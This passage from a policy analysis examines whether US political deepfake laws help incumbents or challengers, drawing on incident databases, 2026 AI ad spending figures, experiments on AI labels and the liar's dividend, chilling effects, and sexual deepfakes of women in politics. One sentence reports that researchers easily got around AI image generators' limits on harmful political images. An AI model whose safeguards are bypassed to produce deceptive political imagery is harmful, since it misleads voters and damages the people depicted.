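| Require actual harm | "Risk" and "likely" harm are vague | Less help before election day |
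| Let only people who were harmed sue | Anyone can sue a satirist | Depicted candidates control the lawsuits |
| Treat flattering and damaging fakes alike | The law burdens only criticism | Opponents can object to a candidate's fake crowd |
| Exempt satire without a label | A compulsory label spoils the joke | More freedom to mock any candidate |

A law with these features might still be struck down. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit exempted the Minnesota Voters Alliance from a separate Minnesota law against false information about voting, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The order applies only to that group, but it suggests that even laws about election procedures can be vulnerable.

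Some of the changes would also make a law look more like an attempt by incumbents to protect themselves. If only harmed candidates can sue, voters and civic groups could no longer sue when an incumbent deceives them with a flattering deepfake. Satirists would be protected from lawsuits by strangers, but the politicians they mock could still sue them.

If a law requires actual harm, a little-known challenger who finds a fake confession online the night before an election may have to wait until voters have believed it before going to court. By then, the law offers little more than an ordinary defamation claim, which the challenger could have brought without it.

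## Effects on satirists, challengers and incumbents

Judges could strike down deepfake laws without deciding whom the laws help. If a law worked exactly as written, who benefited would depend on who makes political deepfakes, who appears in them, and how voters react to the fakes and their labels.

### Incident databases

Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe how they built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. They start with news reports about prominent deepfakes and follow the links to other articles and social media posts. For each item they record who appears in it, who shared it, whether that person presented it as real, and whether the aim seemed to be satire or damage to a reputation. They began with English-language images and videos, mostly from the United States, and at first left out audio-only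 fakes like the Biden robocall.

Roth and Gotsis (2026), in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a paper for the New South Wales Parliament in Australia, found 2,201 deepfakes in the database in April 2026, up from 114 when it opened in January 2024. Some of that growth comes from researchers adding older items. Roth and Gotsis also obtained figures from Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, which recorded 1,722 deepfake incidents worldwide in 2025. Of these, 453 were political and 616 targeted private citizens.

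These totals do not separate incumbents from challengers. A researcher could separate them by checking the names in the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database against election records, but would probably overstate incumbents' share. People who look for deepfakes in the news will find one of a governor more easily than one of a school board candidate.

The database is more useful for showing how few political deepfakes are meant to fool anyone. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 items about the 2024 presidential election by realism and by whether they were flattering or hostile.

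| | Flattering | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

The unrealistic fakes included pictures of P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that animal control officers had killed, supporting Donald Trump's cause. Only about eight items were realistic attacks, the kind that political deepfake laws mainly target. About seven were realistic flattery, so a law limited to harmful fakes would have left out nearly half of the realistic ones. The sample is small and comes from a race in which neither nominee was the sitting president, so it can't show how often incumbents are the targets.

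### Campaign deepfakes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the US Senate in Georgia, released a fake video of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic incumbent. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the campaign wrote the words and used AI to produce Ossoff's voice. The fake Ossoff dismisses the harm a government shutdown might do to farmers, saying, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." The video had a label, but phone viewers could see it only by opening the video in full screen and clicking again to remove a caption.

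Ossoff promised not to use deepfakes, while Collins stood by the tactic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). The promise probably did little to hurt Ossoff's campaign, since an incumbent who can afford plenty of ordinary ads needs deepfakes less.

A month earlier, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released an AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying about the shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera. The committee invented the footage and his cheerful delivery. Schumer was not up for reelection until 2028, so a law limited to candidates on the ballot would not have protected him.

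Wack and colleagues write that in New York's 2025 mayoral race, former governor Andrew Cuomo's campaign released a realistic fake to smear Zohran Mamdani, and others in which Cuomo appeared to do various jobs around the city. A law that exempts fakes made with the subject's consent would restrict the smear of Mamdani but allow the flattering fakes of Cuomo.

Several more cases followed in 2026. In January Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, shared a video of Senator John Cornyn, his opponent in the Republican primary, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI ads against Governor Abigail Spanberger, who had just taken office (The Express Tribune, 2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes the ads in six other contests that autumn. The table combines these cases, though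 not all of the ads are realistic enough to count as deepfakes.

| Main target | Target's position | Sponsor | Sponsor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff | Incumbent senator | Mike Collins | Challenger and congressman |
| Jon Ossoff | Incumbent senator | Senate Leadership Fund | Outside group |
| John Cornyn | Incumbent senator | Ken Paxton | Challenger and state attorney general |
| Kathy Hochul | Incumbent governor | Bruce Blakeman | Challenger and county executive |
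| Josh Shapiro | Incumbent governor | Stacy Garrity | Challenger and state treasurer |
| Chuck Schumer | Senator not on the ballot | National Republican Senatorial Committee | Party committee |
| Abigail Spanberger | Governor not on the ballot | Loudoun County Republican Committee | Party committee |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Candidate for an open Senate seat | Front Line Action | Outside group |
| James Talarico | Candidate for the Senate after Cornyn lost the primary | Ken Paxton | Opponent and state attorney general |
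| Zach Dembo | Candidate for an open House seat | No Going Back PAC | Outside group |
| Zohran Mamdani | Candidate for mayor after the incumbent withdrew | Andrew Cuomo | Opponent and former governor |

Incumbents seeking reelection were the main targets in five of these eleven cases, and none mainly targeted an incumbent's challenger. A law that stopped all eleven would have helped incumbents most, which fits the self-protection critique. But these are prominent cases that reporters chose to cover, and incumbents also make such ads, as the legal threat against Representative Derrick Van Orden shows.

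The four challengers who attacked incumbents all held other public offices, two of them statewide. A deepfake law would have protected one officeholder from another, much as in the Montana mailer dispute.

The El-Sayed ad also shows people who were not running for office. In one scene El-Sayed plays a board game with his half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi, and the podcaster Hasan Piker, and one of the cards reads "Celebrate 9/11". A law that lets only candidates sue would give Abdelhadi no remedy.

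### Who pays for the ads

Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for AI-made ads throughout the 2026 campaign by searching for labels, following news reports and checking ads their staff had flagged. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gives the project's first count, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September update. Solender gives the October totals, and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gives the share without labels.

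| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | Most | Under 30% |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that final spending was $187 million and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures count any ad known to use AI, so they include many that are not deepfakes. One of Blakeman's ads, for example, shows a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to leave money under pillows in Hochul's New York.

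The difference between the parties is much larger than the difference in what their consultants say is acceptable. In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without disclosing it. Whatever the explanation, a rule restricting these ads in 2026 would have hurt Republicans more than Democrats. This partisan effect would have helped incumbents only where Democrats held the seat.

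By October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 on each AI ad the researchers found. The technology therefore does not seem to be used mainly by campaigns that cannot afford advertising. But the researchers' method finds paid ads and would miss most videos that candidates or volunteers post for free.

### Whether fake video persuades more than other lies

States have a better reason to single out deepfakes if a fake video misleads people more than the same lie in print. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants found the videos about as credible as false text or audio. However, a version of the paper dates from 2021, and AI video has improved a lot since then.

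Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 experiment by V. Dan in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged innocent politicians' reputations. Journalists' fact checks greatly reduced or eliminated the damage. In a 2024 experiment, Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber found that deepfakes far from a politician's known positions did more harm than plausible ones. If that result holds generally, laws that cover only believable fakes miss some of the damaging ones.

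None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. Łabuz and Nehring examined deepfakes reported in 11 countries with elections or campaigns in 2023 and found none that had decided the result. The Australian Electoral Commission has also seen no evidence of AI-made material deciding an election. Ten days before the American midterms, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect was still unknown. Campaigns and groups spent more than $164 million on advertising in that year's Texas Senate primaries, so Paxton's win over Cornyn in a May runoff can hardly be attributed to one dancing video.

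If deepfakes rarely change votes, a law that stops them does little to protect incumbents, challengers or voters. Its main effect might then come from discouraging lawful speech. Very close races are the exception, because a fake that moved a hundred votes could decide one.

### What a label does to the sponsor

Most of the laws require a label rather than ban the ad, so their effect depends heavily on how voters respond to labels. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people political ads by fictional candidates, some with AI labels. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, participants rated candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when their ads had labels. In attack ads, the label harmed the attacker more than the person attacked.

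A label law could therefore help incumbents even if it never removed an ad. Four of the five attacks on incumbents in the table came from challengers' own campaigns, which would have faced this penalty if they had labeled their ads honestly. The penalty might be smaller for an outside group, since voters may blame the group rather than the candidate it supports. If so, label laws favor candidates with rich allies, because those allies can run the AI attacks for them.

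The same result also supports the argument that labels protect challengers. Participants had never heard of the fictional candidates, so the experiment resembles a race between two unknowns. The label helped the candidate who was attacked, and it might also help an obscure challenger if an incumbent's campaign used a labeled deepfake against them.

*Disclosed But Not Understood*, from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), reports a later controlled study by political consultants of how a label's presence, size and wording affect trust. The main result was that labels made viewers more distrustful of an ad's message even when the ad contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The consultants make ads for a living and have an interest in showing that labels are harmful,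 but their result agrees with the university study. It suggests that a campaign might suffer for labeling an accurate ad that used AI only for an illustration.

Distrust does not necessarily make people ignore a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared written policy arguments with an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI label had no detectable effect on persuasion compared with no label (a difference of 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96), even though about 95 percent of those who saw it believed that AI had written the message.

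*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with chatbots. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion, which suggests that a label's content matters. Montana's label, which calls the work false, may therefore reduce persuasion more than a label that only mentions AI.

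The findings of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) fall between these results. In a representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think the article was less accurate but had limited wider effects.

These last three experiments tested arguments or news, not false footage of a person. Viewers who see a label on a fake bribery video learn that its central claim is untrue, whereas an argument for a tax cut can be just as good if AI wrote it. The safest conclusion is that labels somewhat reduce trust in the sponsor. They may also undo the damage to the person in a deepfake, but that is much less certain.

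### Calling a true recording fake

Deepfakes can also help politicians who really did misbehave. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments conducted in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had made an offensive remark. Some then read a reply in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. One kind of reply stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, and the other blamed political opponents.

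False denials increased support for politicians after written reports of a scandal. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal with no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a false denial. Across the experiments, replies about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and replies blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A gain of that size would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of support to about the 57th or 58th.

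Denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, in late 2022, for the reply blaming opponents. By then, 8 percent of people had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest this greater familiarity as one possible reason for the change, along with the partisan mood just after an election. If familiarity was the reason, denials of real videos may well work better in 2026, when voters have seen many convincing fakes.

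Anyone with something to hide has this advantage, but incumbents have more of their conduct on record and more reporters to repeat their denials. A deepfake law could reduce the advantage if voters came to assume that unlabeled videos were real. It could also give a dishonest official a more impressive way to deny a real recording, by filing a complaint that calls it a deepfake. Representative John Fitzpatrick's complaint in Montana may have come close to this, if Trish Schreiber was right that her ad used only his real words, slowed down. Such cases may be uncommon, since Roth and Gotsis found just 13 items in the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database that turned out to be genuine.

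### Evidence of chilling

Nobody can count the videos that people decided not to post. Lawsuits provide some evidence, because plaintiffs usually have to tell the court what speech a law threatens, as Dawn O'Brien did in Hawaii. But Hawaii's law applied during only part of one election season before a judge struck it down, and most of California's 2024 law applied for even less time. Other plaintiffs, including Dan Bartel's committee in Montana and The Babylon Bee in New Mexico, published first and sued afterward.

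The lawsuits could exaggerate plaintiffs' fear and miss the people whom the laws frighten most. Plaintiffs have a reason to emphasize their fear, because they must show a credible threat of enforcement to sue. They are also unusually determined and have lawyers, who often work for free. Someone who quietly deletes a joke after reading about a $10,000 fine will not appear in a court record.

The most concrete examples of silenced ads still come from older laws against campaign lies. Under those laws, an Ohio billboard owner refused an ad and a Massachusetts committee withheld one. Charter told Hawaii legislators that it removes ads after receiving legal demands, which suggests that the same could happen under a deepfake law. Refusals by AI companies are weaker evidence. Walker and colleagues note that leading providers had tried to limit harmful political images, and that researchers easily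 got around the limits. When a satirist can't get an image generator to draw a senator, the reason may be the company's policy rather than a state law.

The advertising figures are evidence against widespread fear among professional campaigns. Between May and October 2026, the number of known AI ads rose from 33 to 220, while the share with labels fell. Some of the unlabeled ads ran in states with no label rule, such as Georgia, so the figures do not show how many campaigns broke the law. But professional campaigns can pay lawyers to tell them what is legal, so one would expect a vague law to scare them least.

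Of the 70 deepfakes from the 2024 election, about eight were realistic attacks and 24 were unrealistic ones, which most of the laws allow. A law that stopped every realistic attack and also deterred a third of the unrealistic ones would remove about eight of each, so about half of the criticism lost would be lawful satire. A survey asking meme makers and campaign volunteers in states with and without these laws what they had decided not to post could help to show whether the real proportion is anywhere near that.

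### How limits could hurt challengers

The argument that deepfake laws hurt challengers begins with the cost of making an ad. Suppose an ordinary ad costs $20,000 to produce and an AI one costs $500. A challenger with $25,000 would have $5,000 left to show the ordinary ad or $24,500 to show the AI one, almost five times as much. An incumbent with $500,000 who switched to AI would have only 4 percent more to spend on showing the ad.

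A shocking video may also spread for free, which matters most to a candidate who cannot afford ads. An incumbent's long record gives a challenger more to attack, and AI can turn a dull vote into a memorable scene, as Collins tried to do with Ossoff's vote on the shutdown. If a law requires a label that lowers trust in the sponsor, or creates a risk of lawsuits, the challenger loses an important tool while the incumbent can still buy ordinary ads.

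Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told The Express Tribune that candidates for lower offices and local political groups were using AI because it was cheap and easy to get. In Georgia, Greg Dolezal used AI ads to get voters' attention in a crowded race against four other current or former state legislators, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). His example weakens the argument that a fake about somebody else cannot introduce its sponsor to voters, since an outrageous enough ad can make its sponsor famous.

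Jonathan Lockwood of Oregon is closer to the poorly funded outsider whom critics have in mind. Lockwood, a former legislative aide, posted a series of AI videos on social media while running for a US House seat, and lost the Republican primary. By July 2026 the Oregon Secretary of State's office was investigating whether Lockwood had broken the state's label law, OPB (2026) reported. Well-funded groups in Georgia were free to run unlabeled deepfakes of a senator because that state had no such rule. The Oregon case shows that a label law can lead to an investigation of a candidate with little more than a social media account.

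Deepfake laws still allow most cheap uses of AI, which weakens this argument. A challenger can use AI to write a script, edit real footage or draw a Tooth Fairy, though some states would require a label. Dolezal's second ad repeated the message of the first without the AI graphics. The laws remove only the savings from showing a real politician in a convincing false scene.

### How limits could help challengers

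The opposite argument is that deepfakes do more harm to unknown challengers, who have trouble getting a denial heard. Voters can also weigh a fake of a governor against years of news, but they may know nothing else about a challenger for the state legislature. If fact checks remove most of the damage, as Dan found, the candidates who suffer most are those journalists do not cover.

Suppose a candidate targeted by a fake loses 4 percent of the vote among people who never see a fact check and 1 percent among people who do. Suppose also that fact checks reach 80 percent of voters in the governor's race and 10 percent in the challenger's.

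| Candidate | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) | 1.6% |
| Unknown challenger | (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 4) | 3.7% |

The challenger loses about 2.3 times as much from each fake as the incumbent does. The earlier example had 70 fakes of incumbents and 30 of challengers, so with these invented numbers a law that stopped the fakes would help both groups about equally.

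The 2025 Irish presidential election shows how a prominent candidate can respond to a deepfake. Days before the vote, a fake video news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and included an announcement that the election was cancelled. She complained to the platforms and to the electoral commission, some platforms removed the video, and national media carried her denial. Connolly won the election. A candidate for a county board could have sent the same complaints but might not have been able to get press coverage for a denial.

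Challengers benefit only if they can afford to use the law and it works quickly enough, which it did not in Montana's primaries. Deterrence would help them more, because it requires nothing from the victim. But established campaigns with reputations to protect are more likely to obey the law than anonymous accounts are.

Neither argument is decisive, because each depends on a number that nobody seems to have measured. The first depends on how much of a poorly funded campaign's reach comes from convincing fakes of opponents, and the second on how much more a fake hurts an unknown candidate than a famous one.

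### Women as targets

Women in politics face sexual deepfakes, which rarely target men. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2025 article reporting more than 35,000 instances of deepfake content depicting 26 members of Congress on pornographic websites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, nearly one in six of the women in Congress. Men are sometimes victims too. In Malaysia, blackmailers threatened ten politicians, at least four of them men, with sexual deepfakes and demanded $100,000.

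A law that protected the 26 members of Congress from sexual deepfakes would protect incumbents, but it would be strange to call that entrenchment, since voters learn nothing about an official's record from such images. The images may also keep challengers off the ballot. Roth and Gotsis describe concerns that they deter women from entering politics, staying in it or seeking leadership positions. A count of candidates targeted by deepfakes would not include a woman who decided not to run because of what happened to a member of Congress.

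This is a strong argument for laws against sexual deepfakes but a weaker one for political deepfake laws, many of which apply only near an election and require an intent to affect it. People make sexual deepfakes all year and for other reasons. The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, already makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Political deepfake laws add more protection for women when the fake is not sexual, such as an invented outburst or confession, but they protect men from those fakes in the same way.

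### Vote shares and reelection rates

None of the research described here links political deepfake laws to vote shares or reelection rates. The studies of campaign spending limits could measure the limits' effects on election results because they covered many elections under different rules. But most deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, and AI ads became common only in 2026.

Comparing reelection rates in states with and without deepfake laws would not settle whether the laws protect incumbents. Suppose 400 members of the US House seek reelection, 250 of them in states with a law and 150 in states without one, and about 95 percent win. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to 4.4 percentage points between the two groups. The comparison would probably miss even a large effect, such as the laws keeping two more incumbents in every hundred in office.

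State legislative elections would make a better test because there are thousands of races. Researchers could compare the change in incumbents' margins after a state's law took effect with the change in states that had not yet passed one. They would need to look separately at close races and at races with poorly funded challengers. They would also need to record which candidates appeared in deepfakes, because a law could help some challengers and hurt others by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.
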